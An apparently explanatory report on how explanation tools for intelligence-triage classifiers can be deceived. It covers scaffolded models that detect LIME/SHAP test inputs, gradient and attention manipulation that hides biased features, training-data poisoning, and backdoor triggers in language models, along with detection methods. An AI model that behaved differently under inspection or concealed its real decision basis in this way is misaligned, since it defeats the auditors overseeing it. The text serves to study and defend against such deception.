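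Across three sets of short texts, cleaning the input this way reduced the average success of PromptAttack from 37% to 24%, and that of a stronger version from 43% to 24%. On long film reviews, success fell only from 39% to 30%. The same attack almost always failed against undefended GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, though on different tasks. Replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with one of these models might therefore have helped more than cleaning its input. The experiment doesn't show whether cleaning works against guided paraphrases.

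Two people also rated the explanations in 40 cases. In 72.5% of them, at least one rater would have trusted the system on similar texts, compared with 42.5% when the model explained its changes without step-by-step reasoning. But the defence had worked in all 40 cases, so the ratings can't show whether the explanations would help a reader notice a bad repair.

In one film review, the model changed "I hate the movie" to "I love the movie" because the rest of the review was positive. A bad repair like this could be a serious problem in intelligence work, because an analyst who saw only the cleaned version of an intercepted message could attribute words to the sender that they never wrote. The analyst can find every change by comparing the two versions, but the model's explanation of why the original wording was there is still a guess.

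The method is also too slow and expensive to use on every message in a large collection, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. An agency could reserve it for messages that score just below the threshold, but a successful paraphrase may score far below that range.

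## How a model can be built to deceive LIME and SHAP

Whoever builds the classifier can also influence which words an analyst sees highlighted, even if the agency computes the highlights itself with a standard tool such as LIME or SHAP. Both tools send the model altered copies of a message, so a dishonest supplier can build a model that detects those copies and treats them differently from real messages. A target who can only write messages, like the senders in the previous sections, can't do this because it requires control of the model.

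### How LIME estimates attributions

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) only sends texts to a model and reads the scores, so it needs no access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* for predictions that nobody should act on in blind faith, and gave terrorism detection as an example.

Suppose a model outputs 1 for any message that contains "attack" and 0 for any other. To explain the output for "the attack will be tomorrow", LIME makes altered copies of the message, 5,000 by default. For each copy, it draws a random number from one to five and deletes that many words at random. It sends the copies to the model and records the outputs.

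LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. With the default settings described in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), a copy of a five-word text has a weight of 0.91 with one word missing, 0.67 with two, 0.34 with three and 0.09 with four.

Finally, LIME fits a linear model g to the outputs, much like the toy classifier that added up word weights:

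g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅z₅

Here z is an altered copy, and each zⱼ is 1 if word j is still there and 0 if it isn't. LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the real model's output for the copy, π(z) is the copy's weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty takes the form of a limit on how many words can have a coefficient other than zero. The coefficients are the attributions.

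In this example, the output is 1 in every copy that kept "attack" and 0 in every copy that lost it, so a coefficient of 1 for "attack" and 0 for every other word fits perfectly. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, with enough copies, LIME gives this result for any model that only checks for one word.

More complicated models leave more room for error because a linear model can't describe strong interactions between words. The attributions also depend on how quickly the weights fall as more words are removed, and there is no principled way to choose that rate. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at one rate and in favour of it at another, with the same model and text.

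LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell forum posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of new posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. An agency would want to find such flaws before buying a classifier, so a dishonest supplier would have reason to hide them.

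Explaining many messages with this method takes a lot of computation. An agency that selects about 10,000 messages a day, as in the earlier example, would have to run its classifier 50 million times a day to explain each one with 5,000 copies.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the rule to models by treating the words or other inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

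Suppose a model outputs 1 only if a message contains both "attack" and "convoy", and it receives the words of "attack the convoy" one at a time. The output stays at 0 until both "attack" and "convoy" have appeared, so the later of the two gets all the credit. Each is the later one in half of all possible orders, so each word's average credit, called its Shapley value, is 0.5. "The" never changes the output, so its Shapley value is 0.

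In general, the Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

F is the set of all words in the message, and the sum runs over every set S of words that doesn't include word i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The last bracket is the change in the model's output when word i is added to S.

Most models can't process an input with unknown parts, so SHAP fills those parts with values from background examples and averages the outputs. This gives the average prediction for the background examples when every part is unknown, and the prediction for the message when every part is known. As the parts become known in a given order, each is credited with the change in output, so the credits add up to the difference between those two predictions. Averaging the credits over orders doesn't change the total.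 Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and LIME doesn't guarantee it.

The earlier toy classifier, with weights of +2.0 for "attack" and +0.5 for "tomorrow" and a constant of −1.0, shows the sum at work. Suppose 1% of background messages contain "attack" and 4% contain "tomorrow". The average score is then −1.0 + 0.02 + 0.02 = −0.96. For a model that adds up independent words, the Shapley value is the weight times the difference between the word's presence here and its average presence:

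- "attack": 2.0 × (1 − 0.01) = 1.98
- "tomorrow": 0.5 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.48

The two add up to 2.46, which is exactly the distance from −0.96 to the message's score of +1.5.

A 30-word message has more than a billion possible sets S, too many to try, so Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, samples some of them. It then fits a linear model as LIME does, but with different weights. The complete message and the empty one have infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up correctly.

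### A model that recognises the test

LIME and SHAP draw their conclusions from altered inputs that a model would rarely encounter in ordinary use. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this with a scaffolded model, which has three parts. A detector decides whether an input is real or altered. A real rule f handles the real inputs, and a harmless rule ψ handles the altered ones:

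e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) if x looks altered

Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated in a similar way, with software that recognised an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly while it lasted.

A text classifier could, for example, judge whole sentences by whether they contain "attack" and sentences with missing words by whether they contain "tomorrow". It would select "the attack will be tomorrow" because it contains "attack". The table compares this classifier with an honest one that always looks for "attack".

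| Altered copy | Weight in LIME | Honest model | Scaffolded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the attack will be" | 0.91 | 1 | 0 |
| "the will be tomorrow" | 0.91 | 0 | 1 |
| "the will be" | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| "attack tomorrow" | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |

For the honest model, LIME gives "attack" a coefficient of 1. For the scaffolded model, it gives "tomorrow" a coefficient of 1 and "attack" a coefficient of 0, because "tomorrow" is the only word that affects the model's output on the copies. SHAP's attributions match these coefficients if it treats a deleted word as unknown. The analyst sees "tomorrow" highlighted on a message that the model selected for "attack". LIME has correctly described how the model treats the copies, but this is unrelated to how it treats real messages.

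The trick works less well if a message lacks the decoy word. The scaffolded model also selects "the attack will be tonight", but it outputs 0 for every altered copy, so LIME assigns no importance to any word. SHAP's attributions, however, must add up to 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 only when the last missing word is restored, whichever word that is, so each of the five words gets 0.2. A blank or even highlight would look strange to an analyst, so a supplier would need a decoy that occurs in most of the messages the model selects.

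### Experiments on criminal justice and credit data

Slack and colleagues tested scaffolded models on three tables of data, none of which contained text. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, each labeled by risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and German credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The real rule used only race in the models for COMPAS and for Communities and Crime, and only gender in the model for German credit.

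The harmless rule used a decoy, which was the loan payment as a share of income in the German data and a column of random values that the researchers added in the other two datasets. The detector was a random forest of 100 decision trees, trained on real rows and on rows altered the way LIME or SHAP alters them. For tables, LIME adds random noise to each value instead of deleting anything, while SHAP replaces some values with background ones.

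The table shows how often the attack worked on rows held back from training. For LIME, this is the share of rows where the decoy ranked first, and for SHAP, the share where race or gender no longer ranked first. The last column gives the share of real rows on which the model built to deceive SHAP made the same decision as the real rule.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement with the real rule (SHAP) |
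|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The models built to deceive LIME made the same predictions as the real rule on every row. For one defendant, the attack changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and its coefficient for the decoy from 0 to 0.42.

SHAP was harder to deceive than LIME, particularly with two decoys. The harmless rule then depended on whether the two decoys differed, so neither was informative alone. Slack and colleagues attribute the difference to local accuracy. When no single column explains a prediction, SHAP still has to divide the whole amount among the columns, and some of it goes to race.

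The 75% agreement on Communities and Crime would be a serious weakness. The harmless rule used a random column, so it would have matched the real rule about half the time by chance. Disagreement on 25% of rows therefore suggests that the detector mistook roughly half of the real rows for altered ones. An agency might well notice that such a model performed badly. But the problem may not be typical. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) rebuilt the attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* and reached 97% to 99% agreement on the same data.

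The detector's accuracy affects the two tools differently. On COMPAS, LIME kept finding race until the detector's F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, approached 0.8, and then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45 but declined slowly, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment, mostly with the original code, and got nearly the same curves.

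A supplier also needs to know which tool the agency will use. Models built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, and models built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing the settings of either tool made little difference.

Each of these models relied on a single column, which made the deception easy to measure. The experiments don't show how well a scaffold would hide one of the thousands of influences on a working classifier.

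### Who could use a scaffold, and whether it would work on text

The adversary in these experiments trains the model, deploys it and lets an inspector send it queries. In intelligence work, that would be a supplier or an insider. A supplier might make the explanations highlight violent words to hide that its classifier flags messages because of the sender's dialect or religion. An agency could hide the same thing from an outside oversight body. A company with no bias to hide might still want to keep competitors from learning how its model works.

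Scaffolding is useful to a supplier only if the inspector runs the explainer and can't look inside the model. A supplier that also writes the display software doesn't need scaffolding, because it can make the display shade any word. An agency that has the code might find a separate detector and a switch by reading it.

There appears to be no published test of a scaffolded text classifier. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) lists text among the subjects for future work. In the closest experiment on text, Burger and Chen (2023) manipulated LIME's attributions by rewording the text, without changing the classifier (*Are Your Explanations Reliable?*). The claim that scaffolding would work on text is therefore an inference from how LIME and SHAP operate.

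It seems reasonable to assume that a model can tell LIME's altered copies from real messages. Deleting random words produces phrases like "the will be", which a language model should easily recognise as damaged. Long texts are damaged even more. LIME is as likely to delete 150 words of a 200-word message as one, so only 5% of the copies lose ten words or fewer. With the default settings, those nearly intact copies carry about a tenth of the total weight.

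But real messages can look damaged too, especially after faulty transcription or translation. "Attack tomorrow" could be a real text message or an altered copy. If the detector mistook many such messages for altered copies, the classifier would apply the harmless rule to them and miss messages it was supposed to select.

### More realistic alterations

If altered inputs looked like real ones, the detector could not tell them apart. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of house prices, where SHAP may combine the size of a large house with the price of a small one, which hardly ever happens in real data. They replaced this kind of alteration with programs that learn from the training data which values go together and generate new rows that follow those patterns.

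They tried three such generators, based on random trees, a network of bell-shaped curves, and an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses data and reconstructs it). They tested each against every type of attacker, including those who had trained their detectors on rows from the same generator, and measured how often race or gender ranked first.

The generators based on trees and curves made LIME much harder to deceive on COMPAS and German credit. They failed on Communities and Crime, where many columns are shares of the same total, such as the percentages of different ethnic groups. The generators probably didn't reproduce these exact relationships, so the detector could still pick out rows whose shares didn't add up correctly. The autoencoder made LIME easier to deceive than before, perhaps because the researchers chose its settings badly.

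SHAP did best with the tree-based generator but remained easier to deceive than the improved LIME. SHAP mixes generated values with values from the row under inspection, and the combination can still look unnatural. IME, an older method that also estimates Shapley values, resisted the attack fairly well without any change. It is slower because it averages many direct comparisons instead of fitting a linear model.

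When the model was not built to deceive, the better alterations hardly changed SHAP's attributions but changed LIME's considerably. An agency that switched to the new version of LIME would get different highlights for the same messages, without knowing which set was more faithful. The generators need data similar to the model's training data. An agency has plenty of intercepted messages, but an outside overseer might not.

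For text, *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes a version of LIME in which a language model replaces the removed words with fluent text. For example, it might replace "attack" in the toy message with "meeting", giving "the meeting will be tomorrow". The scaffolded model would classify this as a real message, apply its real rule and output 0. It would output 1 for "the attack will be postponed". With enough such copies, LIME would correctly attribute the output to "attack".

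However, the choice of filler affects the result. If the language model replaced "attack" with "raid", a classifier that had learned both words would still select the message, and "attack" would appear not to matter. A supplier might also train its detector to recognise text written by a language model. *LIME-LLM* aims to make attributions more faithful and stable in general, and compares its method with LIME, SHAP and another generative method.

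### Looking for signs of a scaffold

An agency can also check whether a model treats altered inputs inconsistently. Carmichael and Scheirer built a test for this, called CAD-Detect. The inspector collects real rows and asks the model to label them. For any further row, the test finds the 15 most similar rows in the collection and compares their labels with the new row's label:

score = d(other) / [d(other) + d(same)]

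In the experiments, d(same) was the distance to the farthest row with the same label among the 15 rows, and d(other) was the distance to the farthest row with a different label. A low score means the label is out of place. The score is 0 if none of the 15 rows has the same label.

In the toy example, the real messages most similar to "the attack will be" would probably also contain "attack", and the scaffolded model would have selected them. The altered copy would therefore stand out because the model did not select it.

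A single odd label is weak evidence, so CAD-Detect compares the scores of all the altered rows with those of fresh real rows. It reports one number, which is larger when more of the altered rows' labels are out of place. The table shows the results for three honest models and five scaffolded ones per tool.

| Tool | Honest models | Scaffolded models |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
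| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 would catch every scaffolded model without a false alarm. For LIME, the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because LIME's less realistic alterations make even the labels of a model without scaffolding look odd. Over ten trials, the two scores on either side of that gap each varied by about 0.01, the width of the gap. An inspector who had to choose a threshold before seeing these results could easily have chosen a bad one.

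A companion method, CAD-Defend, discards altered rows whose labels look suspicious and generates new ones until there are enough to explain the prediction. On COMPAS, this brought race back to the top of the rankings. It did less well in one of the LIME tests on Communities and Crime, where race ranked second more often but not first. CAD-Detect still detected the scaffold in that test.

Both methods depend on a good measure of similarity between inputs, which is harder to define for messages than for rows of a table. "The attack will be tomorrow" and "the attack will be on Netflix tomorrow" share most of their words but mean different things. The inspector must also send the model very many altered inputs. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier might notice the inspection and change its behaviour, so Carmichael and Scheirer recommend sending the queries slowly.

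### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

LIME withstands a poor detector, and SHAP fails only gradually against a good one. Chauhan and colleagues tried to combine these strengths in SHLIME, which multiplies each column's LIME value by its SHAP value. On COMPAS, SHLIME identified the bias in more than 80% of cases until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75. Beyond that, its success rate fell more gradually than LIME's.

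The researchers used detectors built to deceive LIME or SHAP, but none built to deceive the combination. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, because a supplier that knew about SHLIME would train a detector on both kinds of alteration. They tested only COMPAS and did not measure how well the combined attributions work for honest models.

Multiplying the two tools' scores is also a questionable way to combine them. Suppose a scaffold deceives LIME completely but not SHAP, so that LIME gives race 0 and the decoy 0.42, while SHAP gives race 0.4 and the decoy 0. Both products are 0, so random noise decides which column ranks first. An inspector who compared the two results directly would see that they contradict each other. That would be a good reason to investigate, though not proof of deception, because LIME and SHAP can also disagree about models that weren't built to deceive.

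### When the attacker knows the defence

A supplier that knows how an agency alters its inputs can train the detector on the same alterations. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's tests included such attackers, so their results for COMPAS and German credit are more convincing than if they had tested only the original attack. An agency can make such training harder by keeping its choice of tool and generator secret.

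The supplier can also require the detector to be more certain that a row is real before the model uses race. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied this threshold in a further test on COMPAS. Stricter settings hid race more often, but race still ranked first on enough rows to alert an inspector, who would need only a few such attributions to become suspicious. Stricter settings should also have a drawback for the supplier, because the model will apply the harmless rule to more of the real cases.

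A model could instead use its scaffold only occasionally. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test this, but they cite earlier work in which infrequent manipulation was difficult to detect. CAD-Detect compares whole groups of inputs, so a few false answers might not move its score above the threshold.

A supplier can also build a deceptive model without a scaffold. In *Crushing the Evidence*, Kumar and Kasyap (2026) trained a neural network to react to a hidden trigger while keeping the trigger's attribution close to zero. The network does not switch between two rules, so CAD-Detect found nothing unusual. The network's CAD-Detect scores were below 0.01 on all four tabular datasets, compared with 0.19 to 0.22 for scaffolded models and a detection threshold of about 0.11.

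Those scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because ordinary networks with a hidden trigger and no added disguise also passed CAD-Detect on all four datasets. The test checks only for scaffolds. On every dataset, the scaffolded models' accuracy is exactly 0.10 percentage points below that of the ordinary network with a trigger, and their success rate is exactly 0.20 points below. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the researchers had measured each separately.

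Kumar and Kasyap also checked the attributions with integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, which use the network's internal calculations, rather than with LIME or Kernel SHAP. LIME might have exposed the trigger. Adding the trigger made the network give the attacker's chosen label in at least 90% of cases, so removing it should often change the label back, and LIME would record that change.

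## Poisoned training and misleading gradients, attention and quotations

A scaffolded model deceives only those tools that send it altered copies of a message. An agency that holds the model's file can instead compute highlights from the network's gradients or attention weights, but whoever trained the network can manipulate both. Training can also corrupt the quotations that a language model gives as its reasons. People outside the supplier may be able to do this too, because they may have written some of the training text.

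### Highlights from gradients

A gradient is a slope. It measures how fast a model's output changes when an input changes slightly. In the toy classifier, each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't:

score = 2.0 × attack + 0.5 × tomorrow − 1.0

The slope is 2.0 for "attack" and 0.5 for "tomorrow". A neural network represents each word i as a list of numbers xᵢ, called an embedding, and has a slope for every number in the list. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, turn these slopes into attributions with a common formula:

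aᵢ = |∇ᵢL · xᵢ| / Σⱼ |∇ⱼL · xⱼ|

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and ∇ᵢL is the list of slopes for word i. The dot means to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. Dividing by the total makes the attributions sum to 1. For the toy message, "attack" gets 0.8 and "tomorrow" gets 0.2. A saliency map is a display that shades each word by its attribution.

This slope describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the message. Another method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight path from a blank input x′ to the real one:

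IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here f is the model's output, and t runs from 0 at the blank input to 1 at the message. In practice, a program computes the slope at several points on the path, ten in Wang and colleagues' tests. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the message and the blank input.

### A second network that takes over the gradients

A slope can be steep even where the output hardly changes, as on a floor with fine ripples. Suppose a supplier adds such a ripple to the toy classifier:

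score = 2.0 × attack + 0.5 × tomorrow + 0.01 × sin(200π × the) − 1.0

The new term is 0 whether "the" is present or absent, so every message keeps its old score. But when "the" is present, the term's slope is 0.01 × 200π, or about 6.3. As a result, "the" receives about 72% of the attribution, and the share for "attack" falls from 80% to 23%. An analyst would see "the" highlighted, although the word never affects a decision.

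Wang and colleagues produced this effect by training a small network to place its attributions on chosen words and to give the same output for every label, so that it would not influence the decision. They then added its output to that of a BERT model. In the combined model, BERT determined the predictions while the small network dominated the gradients.

Wang and colleagues also interleaved the two networks' parameters. The merged network was the same size as BERT-large, a standard larger version of BERT, and ran on BERT-large's ordinary code. An agency reading that code would find no separate detector or switch. They expected the merger to be hard to spot in the parameters, but did not study concealment in depth.

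The table shows the results when the chosen words were stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). The last three columns give the share of texts in which a stop word had the highest attribution, before and after the merger. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the text with random noise added to their embeddings.

| Task | Accuracy | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
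|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film reviews | 92.7% → 92.2% | 14% → 97% | 13% → 96% | 10% → 10% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 90.7% → 90.4% | 5% → 79% | 5% → 72% | 4% → 4% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 77.0% → 73.4% | 12% → 41% | 13% → 40% | 8% → 14% |
| Surgeon or physician, from a biography | 95.9% → 95.5% | 3% → 88% | 2% → 79% | 3% → 7% |

On the first two tasks, the merged model made the same prediction as the original for 98% to 99% of texts. The exception was question answering, where accuracy fell noticeably and the effect on the highlights was much weaker.

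The researchers used the biographies to test whether the method could hide a bias. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers had removed most of the exceptions to make the classifier rely on gender. The average attribution of gender pronouns was 15% above that of the average word in the original model and 56% below it after the merger. The second network was trained only on film reviews, so a supplier could prepare one such network and attach it to several products.

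Integrated gradients mostly withstood the attack. Wang and colleagues say this is because the method gives equal attributions to two models whose outputs are equal on all inputs. Plain gradients have that property too, so it can't be the whole explanation. Averaging the gradients along a path probably matters more. Two models with nearly equal outputs can have very different slopes at one point, but much of the difference cancels out along the path. In the toy example, the ripple goes up as often as it goes down, so its average slope is 0 and integrated gradients give "the" an attribution of 0.

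That protection has limits. When the researchers also trained the original network to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked a stop word first in 47% of film reviews, up from 10%, with no loss of accuracy. On the sentence-pair task, the figure rose to only 6%.

LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, so this attack doesn't affect them. Wang and colleagues did not know whether one model could distort the results of every kind of tool at once, and they recommended using several tools that work as differently as possible.

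### Training a model to hide words from its attention

Attention weights are cheaper than gradients, because the network computes them anyway. In a simple classifier with attention, each word has a vector hᵢ, and the network combines these vectors into a single vector c:

αᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

c = Σ αᵢhᵢ

The network learns q in training. The attention weights αᵢ each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A weight of 0.7 on "attack" does not necessarily mean that the word accounts for 70% of the reason for the decision, though some displays shade words on that assumption.

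Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

A is the total attention on the forbidden words, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is 4.6λ if these words get 99% of the attention and 0.01λ if they get 1%.

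The researchers chose four tasks in which the forbidden words were useful. The first was to classify a person as a surgeon or a physician. The second was to identify a person's gender from a biography, with labels based only on the pronouns. The third was to classify a film review with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence attached, and the whole review was forbidden. The fourth was to predict from a reference letter whether a university had admitted the student, and the student's rank and percentile were forbidden.

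The table shows results for BERT, which has many sets of attention weights, called heads. The attention figures are for the head that put the most weight on the forbidden words.

| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention | Deceptive training: accuracy, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2%, 99.7% | 97.1%, under 0.001% |
| Gender | 72.8% | 100%, 99.7% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
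| Film review | 50.4% | 90.8%, 96.2% | 90.7%, under 0.01% |
| Reference letter | 68.2% | 74.7%, 28.9% | 76.7%, 0.6% |

The film reviews are the clearest case. A model that couldn't use the review could only guess, so one that is right 90.7% of the time must be using it. Simpler networks couldn't always do the same. The accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence, fell from 76.9% to about 61% on this task.

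Pruthi and colleagues found two ways models got around the penalty. An LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the vector for the word after "she" can carry the gender. When the researchers set the attention on all pronouns to exactly zero, the LSTM still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A simpler network without this mixing made the vectors of the forbidden words larger. A vector 100 times as long with a weight of 0.01 adds as much to c as an ordinary vector with a weight of 1. Zeroing the attention in this network reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

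The researchers also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with deceptive attention. They rated the deceptive highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale, probably because the shading had moved to sensible words such as "medicine".

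Three students is a very small sample, though they agreed almost perfectly. The 66% also isn't the true share of predictions that depended on gender. Gender words added only about three percentage points to the LSTM's accuracy, so the students may have been too suspicious of the ordinary highlights as well as too trusting of the deceptive ones.

### Making a filter learn the wrong words

Both manipulations require control of the training procedure. A surveillance target can't add a penalty term to an agency's software, but might be able to get messages into its training data.

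In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues gave an early demonstration of what such messages can do by attacking SpamBayes, the spam filter that Wittel and Wu had earlier tried to evade with padding. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrained the filter on the email it received. The attacker sent messages stuffed with ordinary words, and the organisation correctly labelled them as spam. The filter then learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate email.

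The attack messages contained either a 98,568-word English dictionary or the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an online discussion system. Adding 101 messages with the Usenet words, or 1% of the training set, to 10,000 others made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email as spam or "unsure", enough that most users would have switched it off.

But the attack emails were far longer than ordinary ones. When they made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other emails combined, so they should be easy to notice. Nelson and colleagues also designed a defence that measures how much each new message worsens the filter and excludes the harmful ones from training. In a small test, it caught every dictionary-attack message without discarding any ordinary spam.

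The defence failed against a narrower attack, which aimed to block one email that the attacker expected the victim to receive. For example, a company bidding for a contract might want to block a competitor's offer. The attacker sent 300 messages containing guesses at the words in that email. Guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the classification of 60% of the 20 emails tested. The defence can't detect this attack because the damage appears only when the expected email arrives.

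For triage, the direct equivalent would be a target whose messages analysts label as relevant. The target could make the classifier select more innocent messages by filling their own with everyday words. That would overload analysts but wouldn't hide anything by itself.

To hide a suspicious word, a group would need analysts to label many messages containing it as irrelevant. Suppose an agency trains a naive Bayes classifier on 1,000 relevant and 100,000 irrelevant messages. "Convoy" occurs in 2% of the relevant ones and 0.2% of the others, so its weight is the natural log of 10, or about +2.3. To bring the weight down to 0, the group would have to add about 1,840 innocent messages about convoys to the training data. If the agency labels one intercepted message in a thousand, the group would have to send about 1.8 million.

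### How a target's words could enter a language model

The labels matter less for a large language model, because most of its training is predicting the next word of ordinary text, which does not require an analyst to label each message.

Intercepted conversations have already been used as such training text. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, Unit 8200 has trained a language model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, and the internet has few transcripts of everyday speech, so even a phone call telling someone to come outside was useful. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had begun to use it. Palestinians who make phone calls may therefore have supplied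 a small part of the training text for a model later used to assess them.

Some attacks can succeed by poisoning only a tiny part of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and inserted documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text, so diluting them in a huge collection of intercepts would offer less protection than one might expect.

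However, producing gibberish is much simpler to learn than "treat messages with this phrase as irrelevant". The poisoned documents also contained both the trigger and the behaviour to copy. A phone call contains no triage verdicts, so it's unclear how a caller could teach a model to give a particular one. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model a specific task, but they controlled the desired answers as well as the questions. In an agency, analysts would write those answers. The trigger would also have to survive transcription. In one of the experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

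Attackers do poison working systems when they can supply the labels. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Surveillance targets have no similar way to label their messages.

The +972 investigation does not mention any attempt to poison Unit 8200's model. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the unit might not notice an attempt and would have little reason to announce one. The NSA and other agencies have published guidance on securing AI training data (NSA, 2025), which shows that the NSA takes the risk seriously but not that an attack has happened.

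### What a backdoor does

Someone at a supplier or a labelling contractor can control both the text and the label, which makes a backdoor much easier to plant. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, define a backdoor by two conditions:

ŷ(x) ≈ y and ŷ(x ⊕ t) = y*

Here ŷ is the model's label, x is an ordinary text and y is its correct label. When someone adds the trigger t to x, the model gives the attacker's chosen label y*.

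To plant a backdoor, the attacker copies some training examples, adds the trigger to the copies and changes their labels to y*. Suppose the trigger is an unusual greeting and y* is "irrelevant". The trained classifier selects "the attack will be tomorrow" but passes over the same message with the greeting. An agency could test the classifier on thousands of messages and find nothing wrong, because none of them would contain the greeting.

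A sender who includes the trigger can write the rest of the message plainly, without adding padding to outweigh suspicious words or replacing those words with code. But somebody has to tell the sender what the trigger is, and anyone who learns it can use it, so a trigger has the same weakness as a shared code.

Removing a backdoor can be difficult even after an agency has found the trigger. One common method trains the model to make more errors on the attacker's examples, which lowers the probability of y* and raises that of other labels. The trigger may then push texts towards a different wrong label, as Chapagain and colleagues explain. A triage classifier with only two labels might start selecting every message that contains the greeting, including innocent ones. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same output with and without the trigger.

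### Checking whether the reason comes from the text

A backdoored language model may reveal its backdoor when it has to explain a label. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in Llama 3 8B and asked it to justify its labels. Another language model rated the relevance of the explanations at about 4.5 out of 5 for ordinary film reviews and 2.0 for reviews with a trigger word. About 17% of the explanations for texts with a trigger named the trigger, for example by claiming that "##" was a positive word. While explaining its labels for these texts, the model relied mostly on the words it had just written and largely ignored the review.

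Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, turned this weakness into a test. Their check, Groundedness Drift, asks the classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary, then measures how little the summary has in common with the text:

drift = 1 − max(word overlap, clause similarity)

Word overlap is the share of the summary's meaningful words that also occur in the text. Clause similarity compares the summary with the closest clause of the text and gives rarer words more weight.

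For the toy message, the summary "An attack is planned for tomorrow" has three meaningful words, and two of them occur in the message, so the drift is at most 0.33. If a backdoored model labels the message irrelevant because "relatives discuss a recipe", no meaningful words match and the drift is 1. The check flags a text for review if its drift is unusually high compared with clean texts that got the same label. It requires 256 clean examples but no knowledge of the trigger or access to the model's internals.

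Liu and Zou tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They trained backdoors into them on five datasets, using four kinds of trigger:

- a rare string of letters
- a pair of rare strings in separate places
- a fixed sentence that may interrupt the text
- a natural-sounding sentence that fits more easily into it

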